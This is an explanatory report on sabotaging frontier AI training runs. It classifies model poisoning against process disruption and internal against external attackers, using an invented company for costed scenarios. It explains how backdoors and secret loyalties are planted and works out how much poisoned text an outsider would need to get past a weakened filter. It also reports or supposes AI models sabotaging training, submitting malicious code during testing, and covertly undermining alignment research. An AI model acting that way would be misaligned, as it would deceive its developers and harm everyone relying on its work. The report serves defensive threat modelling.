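# Sabotage of Frontier AI Training: Model Poisoning, Process Disruption and How to Model the Threat

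## How a frontier model is trained and what a saboteur could target

Sabotage of AI training is a deliberate attempt to make a training run produce a worse model, produce a model that secretly serves someone else, or fail to produce one on time. It differs from theft, where the attacker wants a working copy and has good reason to leave the original intact, and from accidents, which can cause the same damage unintentionally. The main concern is frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best that exist when they are built.

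Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. It also finds that outsiders know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models. Any account of who has access to what during training therefore relies on the few documents developers publish, on press reports and on general engineering practice, and the details will differ between companies.

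### From web pages to a released model

Developers and the data workers they hire first collect text, code and images, then remove duplicates and harmful material and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document published alongside the model), Anthropic lists public web pages gathered by its own crawler, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by other models). The company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and datasets available through the code-hosting site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 also lists Common Crawl, so the two competitors depend in part on the same public archive.

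A saboteur targeting the training data could alter documents, their labels, or the rules that decide which documents survive filtering. Deleting the data store or cutting off a supplier would instead delay training. An unusually wide range of people can influence the data. Employees write the filters, contractors handle the material they label, and anyone can publish a web page for a crawler to collect, though without knowing whether it will get past the filters.

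Pre-training, the long first phase of learning, turns this corpus into a base model. A model consists largely of a vast set of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step of training a language model, the software takes a batch of text, has the model predict what comes next, and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then moves the weights in the direction that should lower the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

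new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on this batch

For each weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A saboteur could target any term in the update rule. Poisoned text changes the batch. An edited line of training code can change the loss or the step size, someone with access to storage can overwrite the old weights, and a faulty chip can return a wrong gradient. Each step also starts from the result of the previous one, so an attacker who only wants to delay training can interrupt the sequence without changing any of these terms.

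Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports that pre-training the original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 chips for it. The people with access to such a run include the engineers who launch and maintain it, the technicians at the data centre and, on rented machines, the cloud company's staff. The software used in the run adds more people to this group. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists the programming frameworks PyTorch, JAX and Triton for Claude Opus 4.7, along with cloud computing from Amazon and Google. All three frameworks are open source, and people outside Anthropic write much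 of their code.

The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which engineers can restart after a failure. Checkpoints also help expose tampering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on covert changes to AI models, points out that developers routinely record the loss at each checkpoint, so crude damage to the weights appears as a sudden jump away from the expected curve. This check works for damage that makes predictions worse in general, but a planted behaviour that appears only on rare inputs would barely change the average loss. Whoever administers the storage could also delete or replace checkpoints, which would remove both the restart point and the evidence.

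A base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it through post-training, in which they train it further on chosen examples, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Some of the feedback comes from people. Anthropic, for instance, engages crowd workers through data platforms to choose between answers and test its models. Other feedback is automatic, as when a program checks whether code runs or a sum is right. A saboteur could target the examples, the ratings or the checking programs. A checker that rewards wrong answers will train the model to give them.

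Fewer people can tamper with post-training data than with web data, because most of it is private. Banerjee and Aarne therefore expect an attacker to need inside access, though the thumbs-up button in a public product gives ordinary users a small influence. They also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because the danger of web poisoning is well known. Outside components can also bring an attack into post-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) considers both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways to attack coding agents.

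Developers test snapshots of the model during training and the final version before release, mostly in-house and partly through external testers. A saboteur who tampers with these tests can mislead the developer about the model without changing the model itself. The developer might then release a damaged model or hold back a sound one. Keeping tests out of the training data is hard even without a saboteur. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into its training data. A model trained on test questions scores higher on them than it should.

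To release a model, engineers combine it with filters, tools and an interface, then offer it as a service or publish the weights for download. Someone with access to the release system could replace the tested weights with others, or block the launch. The developer cannot recall published weights, so a fault discovered afterwards stays in every copy. Updating a model in service usually involves more fine-tuning, and each round exposes the post-training data and code to tampering again.

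Every stage of training relies on code, and access to that code can be broad. The Indian Express, in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with code access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. The article covers who could read the code, but a saboteur would need to change it, and less is publicly known about who could do that.

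AI systems now have insider access too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and its codebase so that it could review a draft risk report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue employee or a rogue AI model could poison synthetic pre-training data, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, or the evaluations, and could corrupt the training code. An agent that both prepares data for the next model and writes the code that checks that data is better placed to sabotage training than most human employees.

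### The four questions of a threat model

Security engineers use a threat model to set priorities among the things that could go wrong. A threat model is a structured statement of what needs protecting (the assets), who might attack it (the attackers), how an attack could arrive (the routes), and what stands in the way (the defences, including those the analysis merely assumes).

The best-known worked example in AI is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The asset is the weights of a frontier model. RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, based on their resources and skill. It lists the ways of reaching and copying the weights, with experts' estimates of how feasible each is for each category of attacker. It also sets out five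 levels of security measures, the highest of which, Security Level 5 (SL5), is intended to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The answers depend on each other. If the asset is a secret file, limiting who can copy it is a strong defence, but that limit does not protect the good behaviour of a model still in training from a poisoned web page. The choice of attacker matters as much. Banerjee and Aarne consider states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. They rate states as the most likely to attack and profit-seeking criminals as much less likely, since ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

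Assumed defences need the most scrutiny. For example, a developer may rely on a second engineer to review every change to the training code. If reviewers only glance at long machine-written changes before approving them, that defence doesn't exist in practice, and every conclusion that relied on it must be reassessed.

### Why most of the work has been about theft

Information security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping secrets from people who should not have them, integrity means keeping data and systems authentic and free of unauthorised changes, and availability means keeping systems working when their owners need them. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, while sabotaging training attacks integrity, for example by poisoning the model, or availability, for example by shutting down the cluster. A saboteur may also breach confidentiality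 to prepare an attack, because someone who has read the data filters can write poisoned data that passes them.

RAND's study deals "exclusively" with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and it names integrity and availability as important matters outside its scope. This focus was sound for its purpose. Weights embody the developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing, and a thief who has them needs little else to use the model without restriction. They are also comparatively easy to guard, because they fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and because few uses require full read access to them. RAND considered the model's design harder to protect, since an engineer can carry it in his head, and training data less under a developer's exclusive control, since so much of it comes from public sources or commercial suppliers.

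Those arguments about theft do not apply to sabotage. Public training data was a poor subject for a study of theft because it is weakly controlled, but that same weakness lets an outsider interfere with training. The size of the weights slows a thief but does not hinder someone who alters a few lines of code or a small set of documents. Controls on reading and copying files do not determine who may change or delete them, or who may shut systems down.

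Banerjee and Aarne judge that RAND's study and related work have partly addressed theft, that integrity has received too little attention, and that the market takes care of availability, since a company loses revenue and customers during an outage. The first two judgements fit the published literature, though companies may well do integrity work that they do not publish. The third is less convincing for training. Customers notice within minutes when a chatbot stops responding, but they do not see training runs, and a developer can lose weeks of training without an outage. Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to recover quickly from broken chips, but a weaker reason to prepare for an opponent who picks the worst moment and makes the damage look like a broken chip. Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks that slow development through the training infrastructure from their scope, but call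 them "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China.

States have historically sabotaged weapons programmes and critical infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne think it unlikely that a state would spend heavily on degrading AI models only as capable as those that existed when they wrote, but they expect that to change as AI becomes central to weapons and their development. The argument for preparing early therefore depends on a forecast about states' motives, and a reader who doubts that forecast can reasonably give the whole subject less weight.

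### An invented developer

The attacks are easier to compare using one fixed example, an invented company called Larkfield. Its figures are also invented. Larkfield is in the middle of a single 90-day pre-training run on 100,000 chips, which it owns and keeps at one site.

| Part of the effort | What Larkfield uses | Who can change it or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | A corpus taken from the public web, filtered in-house | Anyone who publishes online; Larkfield's data team |
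| Post-training data | Examples and ratings from outside suppliers | The suppliers and their contractors; the post-training team |
| Training software | Open-source frameworks with Larkfield's own code on top | Outside maintainers; Larkfield's engineers; its AI agents |
| Cluster | One site, with one power connection | Site technicians; infrastructure engineers; the power company |
| Checkpoints | One saved every six hours | Infrastructure engineers |
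| Internal AI agents | Models that write and test code, with a human approving each change | The teams that train and configure the agents |

GPT-4 took about 90 days to train. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could complete about 70 runs of that size in the same period. Runs may also grow longer. Epoch AI judges that training beyond about nine months makes poor economic sense and projects that frontier systems will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. A longer run gives an attacker more time to get in and more completed training to spoil.

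Larkfield's run uses 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, it costs $432 million, or $4.8 million a day. A crash that engineers notice at once loses at most six hours of computing, worth about $1.2 million, plus the time the cluster is idle during repairs. If a fault enters on day 40 and engineers find it on day 60, they have to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault, assuming they kept one, and repeat 20 days of training at a cost of $96 million.

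## Model poisoning and process disruption as two kinds of harm

The $96 million loss at Larkfield is for the case in which engineers find the fault on day 60. If nobody finds it, Larkfield repeats no training and loses no time, but it releases a faulty model and its customers bear much of the damage.

*Model poisoning* is sabotage that makes the trained model perform worse than it should or behave as the attacker wants. *Process disruption* is sabotage that makes the training effort take longer, cost more or stop. Tampering with the same component can cause either kind of harm. For example, an edit to a line of training code may plant a behaviour in the model, or may only crash the run every few hours.

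The division of sabotage into model poisoning and process disruption is a working classification, not an established standard, though some writers make a similar distinction. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect American AI from theft, malicious modification and sabotage, listed as separate dangers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists "sabotage or poisoning" of training runs alongside theft. Both use "sabotage" to mean something other than tampering with the model, whereas this report uses it for both harms.

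### Why it matters where the damage ends up

The direct loss from disruption has a rough upper limit. If Larkfield loses its whole run on the last day, it has wasted $432 million of computing and 90 days. It may also lose customers because of the delay, but it knows what has happened and can start again.

A poisoned model has no such limit, because other people build on it. *Poison in the Well*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that a contaminated pretrained model may contaminate every system that depends on it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an extreme case in 2028, when a handful of coding agents write most new American software. Chinese intelligence poisons one agent so that it writes exploitable bugs into American code, and the developer takes nine months to find out. By then every system updated with the agent's code is suspect, and companies have to rewrite years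 of software. In a separate blog post, Banerjee doubts part of this scenario because he thinks testing before release could well expose a backdoor that fires across all American code.

Engineers also notice a stalled run sooner or later, because the model does not arrive. Nothing comparable forces them to notice a poisoned one.

Delay can still be the worse harm. In a race between states, losing a few months may matter more than losing the money. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a regime in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage training runs.

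### How other schemes divide the attacks

Banerjee and Aarne split attacks on a model's integrity into two kinds. *Model sabotage* makes the model less capable, for example less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. *Model subversion* plants behaviour that makes the model act in the attacker's interest. Both are model poisoning as defined above. Making a model more expensive to run also counts, because the inefficiency is a property of the finished model.

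Banerjee and Aarne's distinction is useful because it predicts how hard the damage is to find. General damage tends to show up in benchmarks (standard tests of a model's performance), as it does in the loss curve, while a planted behaviour may not. But not everyone uses their terms the same way. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes a state "sabotaging" a rival by planting behaviour that appears only under precisely engineered conditions, which Banerjee and Aarne would call subversion.

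The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more detailed taxonomy. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort poisoning attacks by how widely the damage spreads:

- *Availability poisoning* degrades the model on all inputs. In an early example, researchers attacked a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as suspicious and began to block genuine messages.
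- *Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer on a small number of inputs that the attacker has chosen.
- *Backdoor poisoning* changes its answer on any input that contains a trigger. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had picked.

Vassilev and colleagues use "availability" to mean the availability of a useful service to its users. This differs from the general security sense, in which a stopped cluster is a loss of availability. A spam filter that blocks genuine mail still runs, but its owner switches it off because it has become useless. The damage is in the model, so availability poisoning counts as model poisoning.

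They also use "model poisoning" more narrowly, to mean taking control of the model and its parameters directly. They call inserting or changing training examples "data poisoning". They find model poisoning mostly in federated learning, where many participants send model updates to a central server that combines them, and in supply chains, where a supplier may hand over a model that already contains malicious code.

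Other sources use "poisoning" more broadly. *Development-time threats*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, applies the word to manipulating a model's behaviour through data, code, configuration or parameters. *Poison AI Model*, an entry in PromptRiskDB's online catalogue of attack techniques, also includes any other interference with training that changes the model. The broad sense suits a threat model better because a developer left with a bad model has much the same problem whether the attacker tampered with the data or the code. The threat model can label the route of attack separately.

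Process disruption barely appears in these schemes. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. Banerjee and Aarne set aside attacks that slow training down. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines four classes of attack by their direction between data and models, and cutting the power to a cluster fits none of them. These works all focus on problems specific to machine learning. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but a training team has to deal with both poisoning and disruption, often without knowing at first which one it has.

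| What happens | Working pair | Banerjee and Aarne | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model performs worse at everything | Model poisoning | Model sabotage | Availability poisoning |
| The model errs on a few chosen inputs | Model poisoning | Model subversion, with no type of its own | Targeted poisoning |
| The model leans towards one political side throughout | Model poisoning | Model subversion: ideological bias | Integrity violation, with no type of its own |
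| The model misbehaves when it meets a trigger | Model poisoning | Model subversion: basic backdoor | Backdoor poisoning |
| The model covertly works for someone else | Model poisoning | Model subversion: secret loyalty | Integrity violation, with no type of its own |
| Someone attacks the cluster and the run is late, costs more or stops | Process disruption | Plausible, but out of scope | Left to conventional cybersecurity |

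### From ideological bias to secret loyalty

Planted behaviours range from crude to sophisticated. Systematic ideological bias is at the crude end, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party whenever politics comes up. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about this kind, because the bias appears everywhere and testers can find it by asking many political questions. It is harder to remove than to find, because developers can seldom trace a slant to particular documents among trillions of words, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

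A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Testers who never supply the trigger see an ordinary model. Banerjee describes a trade-off for the attacker: a common trigger reaches many victims but is likely to activate the backdoor during testing, while an obscure phrase is much easier to hide but affects only users whose documents or code contain it. An attacker who can insert the phrase into chosen targets' documents or code partly avoids this problem, but doing so requires a second break-in.

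A *secret loyalty* is a planted disposition to covertly advance a particular party's interests, with or without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne define it more narrowly, as autonomous scheming that serves an attacker and needs no specific trigger. The wider definition allows for mixed cases, which *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* describes with two scales, using a diagram by Kwon and colleagues. The first scale is the range of conditions in which the loyalty appears, and the second is how far the model chooses its own actions instead of carrying out ones the attacker fixed in advance. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that it is doing research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), then undermine that research and pass its loyalty on to the next model. This loyalty has a narrow trigger, but once it is active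 the model has wide freedom to choose its actions.

A secret loyalty would be so dangerous because a model that can judge for itself when it is safe to act avoids the trade-off between reach and concealment. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, starts from the possibility that such a model could help whoever it secretly serves seize power.

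The case for treating this as the most serious form of poisoning assumes that training can reliably instil a chosen disposition and that other people would find it hard to prove the disposition is there. Banerjee states both assumptions explicitly and finds them plausible, but is fairly uncertain. They are in slight tension, since an attacker needs some way to check that the loyalty took hold, and the developer might discover the same check. The case also depends on the model's ability. Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoning method could produce a simple backdoor in a weak model and a scheming agent in a strong one. When they wrote, they judged that existing models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme in this way, but expected that to change soon.

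### Four hard cases

The definitions work easily for a backdoor or a power cut. Four other situations at Larkfield test them harder.

**A disappointing model.** A saboteur changes the training code so that the model learns slightly less from each batch. The run ends on day 90 as planned, but the finished model is only as good as a clean run would have made it by day 75. The damage is in the model, so this is model poisoning. If engineers instead spot the change on the last day, correct it and train for roughly 15 more days to catch up, Larkfield ends with a sound model and an extra bill of $72 million, which is process disruption. The saboteur did the same thing in both cases, but the kind of harm depended on whether anyone noticed.

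The sabotage may be hard to notice. Banerjee points out that an attack could hurt a model's performance in real use without lowering its benchmark scores, and that even a visible drop may be hard to trace to its cause. Nobody at Larkfield knows exactly how good the model should have been. The team may blame its own new training method and abandon it, in which case the sabotage also damages the company's research.

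An attacker starts feeding poisoned documents into the run on day 10, and Larkfield discovers them after day 90. If it kept a checkpoint from before day 10, it must repeat 80 days of training at a cost of $384 million. If the poison had instead been mixed through the corpus from the start, no checkpoint would be clean, and Larkfield would lose the whole $432 million spent on training. In either case, discovering the poison turns the poisoning into an expensive disruption. If the model was already in service, Larkfield's customers have also been using a poisoned model.

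Larkfield could instead try to train out the bad behaviour, which would be far cheaper. It would then have to trust that the training had worked, and Banerjee cites work by Anthropic in which planted backdoors survived standard safety training.

**A false rumour.** A week before launch, an anonymous post claims that an insider has planted a backdoor. Nobody has touched the model, but Larkfield postpones the release to investigate. If the writer invented the story to cause that delay, the post is process disruption that took unusually little effort. A writer who believed the story would have caused the same delay without committing sabotage.

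The rumour works because a developer can hardly prove that a backdoor does not exist. Banerjee suggests running the entire training corpus through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. This could expose both a backdoor and its trigger, provided the developer can guarantee that nobody has tampered with the corpus and has some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. He warns that the check would be expensive. Passing text through a model generally takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it, so Larkfield's check would occupy the cluster for about 30 days and cost about $144 million. Even a clean result would not rule out a backdoor, since the supposed insider might have altered the weights instead of the data. Larkfield cannot safely ignore such claims either, because the next one may be true.

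**A fault with no hostile intent.** A worn chip returns wrong numbers without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption, and the model ends up weaker than it should be. The effect may be identical to the first case, but it is not sabotage because nobody meant to cause it.

### What intent changes

Backdoors can also appear by accident. Banerjee describes an inadvertent one in Grok 4, which trained on data from the social network X. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had posted so many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) on X that the model picked them up, and a short prompt that referred to him was enough to remove its safeguards. He meant people to use his jailbreaks, but there is no evidence that he meant to poison a training run.

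Definitions differ on whether such a case counts. Vassilev and colleagues define both availability and integrity attacks as deliberate interference, and leave ordinary design flaws out of their taxonomy. OWASP's 2026 entry on data and model poisoning is broader. As quoted in Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, it covers "attacks and failures" and lists both an adversary and an unsafe process as possible causes.

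The wider definition makes sense for someone repairing a model, since a backdoor is equally dangerous whoever put it there. A threat model has to keep intent in the definition, because a saboteur who loses one way in will look for another, whereas a worn chip stops being a problem once Larkfield replaces it.

Engineers rarely know at first whether a problem is an accident or an attack. The practical course is to contain the damage the same way in either case, and to preserve the logs and suspect checkpoints so that investigators can determine intent later. A team that assumes an accident and wipes the faulty machine may destroy the only evidence of an attack.

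An attacker's intent also does not determine which of the two harms has occurred. An attacker who tries to plant a backdoor but accidentally crashes the run has disrupted the process, even though the aim was to poison the model. A record of the incident should therefore list the effect and the apparent aim separately.

### Stuxnet and a set of flawed designs

Public examples of one state sabotaging another's technology are rare. Banerjee gives two, both against Iran. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while the operators saw normal readings. In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iran flawed designs for a nuclear weapon.

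Stuxnet is closer to process disruption. It wrecked centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and Iran lost equipment and time. Its false readings show that disruption can be as covert as poisoning. The equivalent attack on AI would keep spoiling parts of a training run while the monitoring screens showed healthy figures. Engineers would see poor progress and look for an innocent explanation.

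Operation Merlin is closer to model poisoning. Flawed designs do their full damage only if the recipients trust them and build from them, much as a poisoned model does its damage when people rely on it. If the recipients find one flaw, they have to recheck everything from the same source, and the operation delays them instead.

The comparison is limited because a broken centrifuge needs replacing, whereas a broken training run can restart from a clean checkpoint if one exists. Two cases are also weak evidence of which kind of sabotage states prefer. Banerjee notes that the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about, since victims dislike admitting them and attackers have no reason to boast.

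### Why one attack can have both effects

Hard cases show that an incident can't always be classed as only model poisoning or only process disruption, though a single label would make it easier to assign the response to one team. The kind of harm changes as people find out about the sabotage. An incident that looks like pure poisoning on the day of release may look like pure disruption a month later, depending on when the developer discovered it.

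It is better to treat model poisoning and process disruption as effects, and to check every attack for both. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, takes a similar approach. It lists eleven types of attack and, separately, eleven types of impact, then links the two lists. Data poisoning, for instance, is linked to both malfunctioning models and leaks of training data. The guide criticises the NIST taxonomy for mixing methods with objectives, so that model poisoning appears under three different identification numbers. Separating attacks from impacts works well here too, but the guide's list of impacts would need changing, because it assumes that conventional security measures are already in place and concentrates on attacks specific to AI.

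It also fits the motives of likely attackers. *Attacking Big Data*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, discusses corrupting China's data sets and denying access to them as alternative ways of slowing its progress in AI. An attacker with that aim may not care whether the poison works or the victim finds it and has to retrain, since either result sets the programme back. But an attacker who wants a secretly loyal model needs the poisoning to go undetected.

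Each kind of harm can also make the other easier. Someone who has replaced a checkpoint with a poisoned copy gains nothing until engineers load it, and crashing the training run at the right time would make them do so. Repeated delays may push a team to shorten its testing before a deadline, which makes the tests more likely to miss poisoning. Conversely, if a developer uses a secretly loyal model to write its training code, that model could slow down the next run.

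The two effects still need to be measured separately. Developers can measure disruption in days and dollars lost, and frequent clean checkpoints reduce both. The harm from poisoning depends on who uses the model, what they use it for, and how long they trust it. A developer that keeps every run on schedule may still not know whether its model has been poisoned.

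## Direct or indirect, internal or external: the attacker's route and position

An attack could poison Larkfield's model or delay its training run. To decide where to put its defences, the company also needs to know what the attacker would tamper with and what access the attacker would start with.

A *direct attack* alters the developer's own data store, code, weights or machines. An *indirect attack* alters something the training effort takes in or depends on, such as public web data, a software library or the power supply. An *internal attacker* is a person, supplier or AI agent that acts through access the developer has granted. An *external attacker* has no such access.

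Insiders and outsiders can each attack directly or indirectly. The two distinctions are easily confused because the typical insider edits company files, which is a direct attack, and the typical outsider publishes a malicious web page, which is an indirect one. But a hacker who breaks into the cluster and edits the training code is an external attacker making a direct attack. An employee who studies the data filter at work, then publishes web pages from home that are written to pass it, is an internal attacker making an indirect one.

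Published work uses "direct" and "indirect" in other senses. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies how attackers could plant backdoors in AI agents through fine-tuning data. It calls poisoning direct when an attacker poses as a data provider and hands over a dataset that already contains bad examples. It calls poisoning indirect when the attacker tampers with a web page or tool, and an agent collecting examples for the developer picks up the poison there. Under the working definition both attacks are indirect, because the attacker alters something outside the developer's systems that the developer then takes in. The definition draws the line at the boundary of those systems because access controls work only inside it. Strict permissions on Larkfield's data store can stop someone from editing a dataset inside it, but they cannot stop a supplier from poisoning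 the dataset before delivery.

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an insider more broadly, as anyone who has or had authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. By that definition, a former engineer who remembers how Larkfield filters its data is still an insider. Under the working definition, he becomes external once Larkfield closes his accounts, though he remains much more dangerous than a stranger.

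### Eight attacks on Larkfield

Two kinds of harm, two routes and two positions give eight combinations.

| Attack | Case at Larkfield | Access, skill and luck needed | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, direct, internal | A post-training engineer adds doctored examples to the training set | Permission to edit the set; knowledge of which examples shape behaviour; little luck | An edit under the engineer's own name |
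| Poisoning, direct, external | Foreign intelligence officers break in and replace a checkpoint with a poisoned copy | A way into the network; great skill; luck that nobody checks the file against a record | Signs of the break-in; a file that does not match its record |
| Poisoning, indirect, internal | A supplier slants the ratings it sells to Larkfield | A contract; knowledge of the subject; luck that spot checks miss the slant | The delivered batch, with the supplier's name on it |
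| Poisoning, indirect, external | A stranger publishes web pages for the crawler to collect | No access; moderate skill; a great deal of luck | Pages somewhere in the corpus, perhaps anonymous |
| Disruption, direct, internal | An aggrieved engineer makes the run crash at irregular intervals | Permission to change how the run operates; ordinary engineering skill; luck that colleagues blame the hardware | Code history and login records |
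| Disruption, direct, external | Hackers break in, erase the checkpoints and crash the run | A way in and an administrator's powers; great skill; luck that no offline copy exists | Obvious damage; signs of the break-in |
| Disruption, indirect, internal | A purchasing manager cancels an order for replacement chips | Authority over orders; almost no technical skill; luck that chips fail before anyone reorders | A cancelled order, which the manager can call a mistake |
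| Disruption, indirect, external | Saboteurs cut the power line outside the site | No access to Larkfield; some skill; luck that backup power and repairs are inadequate | Visible damage, but not necessarily a culprit |

An attacker with inside access relies much less on luck than an outsider does. Banerjee and Aarne describe an outsider's poisoning of pre-training data as a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended effect. They are unsure whether this route could instil a sophisticated secret loyalty, which may require more precise changes to the model, so an outsider may have to settle for a simple backdoor.

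Outsiders may need less luck when a developer uses agents to gather training data. In one experiment, Boisvert and colleagues tampered with 5% of a simulated shopping environment, which put 200 poisoned examples into a set of about 4,000. All the attack routes they tested worked, and a small number of poisoned examples could make the trained agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. But they fine-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and they could ensure that the collecting agent encountered the poisoned content. A real attacker would have to guess which pages a developer's agents will visit.

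Insiders and outsiders also leave different traces. An insider's actions can usually be traced to a named person, so an insider needs an innocent explanation more than concealment. An outsider who publishes poisoned web pages may leave them in public view and still remain unidentified. Logs help against insiders only if the insider cannot edit them, and at many companies the people who run the cluster also run its logs.

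The combination does not determine how much an attack costs. A three-day power cut at Larkfield would leave $14.4 million of chip time idle and waste only the computing done since the last checkpoint. Hackers who erased every checkpoint and crashed the run on day 80 would force Larkfield to repeat $384 million of work. Both attacks are external and disruptive, but only the hackers have to get past Larkfield's own security.

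### Four attackers on the boundary

An outsider who logs in with a Larkfield engineer's stolen password is external, because Larkfield gave the access to the engineer. But "internal" is the more useful label when Larkfield designs its systems. *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2010) points out that a computer can restrict an account but not the person behind it, so anyone who gets into an employee's account can act as that employee. A rule that no account can change the training code on its own would stop both the thief and a dishonest engineer. The external label becomes important once Larkfield discovers the attack, because the logs will show an innocent employee's account.

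The thief may not change anything at Larkfield. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined attack on a coding agent in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of several pre-training engineers and use them to work out how the company filters its data. They then put poison that will pass the filters into public code repositories. Because the poison arrives indirectly, a search for unauthorised changes to the company's own files would find none.

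Staff at a **data contractor** write example answers and deliver them to Larkfield in files. The contractor is internal because Larkfield has given it a part in training and a place to deliver its work. The label "indirect" is more useful, because Larkfield cannot easily vet or watch the contractor's workers but can test every file on arrival. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for data from outside suppliers, and say researchers still need to develop good ways for suppliers to prove their data is sound.

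The internal label matters more if the contractor can also log in to Larkfield's systems. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an unauthorised group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. That incident involved access to a model, not sabotage of training, but someone could abuse a contractor's login to a data store in the same way.

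**A volunteer who maintains a training library** is external to Larkfield, which has never met this person and has granted them no access. The maintainer still has a strong position, because their code runs inside Larkfield's cluster with the same permissions as Larkfield's own. Classifying the attack as indirect rather than external leads to better defences, such as using a fixed version of the library and reviewing each update before it reaches the training run.

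A maintainer can also stop an attack. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted a malicious update to an open-source project during safety testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The project's owner spotted the malicious code and rejected it. A developer that uses hundreds of libraries depends on hundreds of maintainers to be both honest and attentive.

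**An employee who only weakens a filter.** The employee handles no poison and may not know who is producing it. Banerjee and Aarne give a calculation that shows how much this could still help an outsider. They start from an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which about 287,000 tokens of poisoned text were enough to plant a backdoor (a token is a word or part of one). If a filter misses poisoned text at random, then:

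poison the attacker must publish = poison that must get through ÷ share the filter misses

With a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an outside attacker must publish about 287 million tokens. At 99%, the figure drops to about 29 million, so lowering the catch rate by less than one percentage point cuts the amount the attacker must publish by about 90%. The calculation assumes that a much larger model needs the same amount of poison, and that the attacker has not learned to write text that the filter always misses.

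The employee is internal and the change to the filter is direct. Knowing that the attack is direct helps Larkfield more than knowing it is internal, because the filter is Larkfield's own code and it can require a second person to approve changes. Larkfield can also plant known bad samples and check that the filter still catches them, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. Looking for a disloyal employee is less promising, because an honest employee might also loosen the filter to keep useful text that a strict one would discard. If an outside accomplice supplies the poison, Larkfield should classify that separately as an external, indirect attack.

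### Who might attack, and why

The eight cases describe what attackers could do. *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), Hershkovitz's study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, finds plausible routes of attack for states, criminals, corporate competitors, insiders and people with few resources. It argues that poisoning is often easier to attempt than a conventional cyberattack, because the attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it. That supports a long list of possible attackers, but neither the cases nor the ease of poisoning shows who would want to attack.

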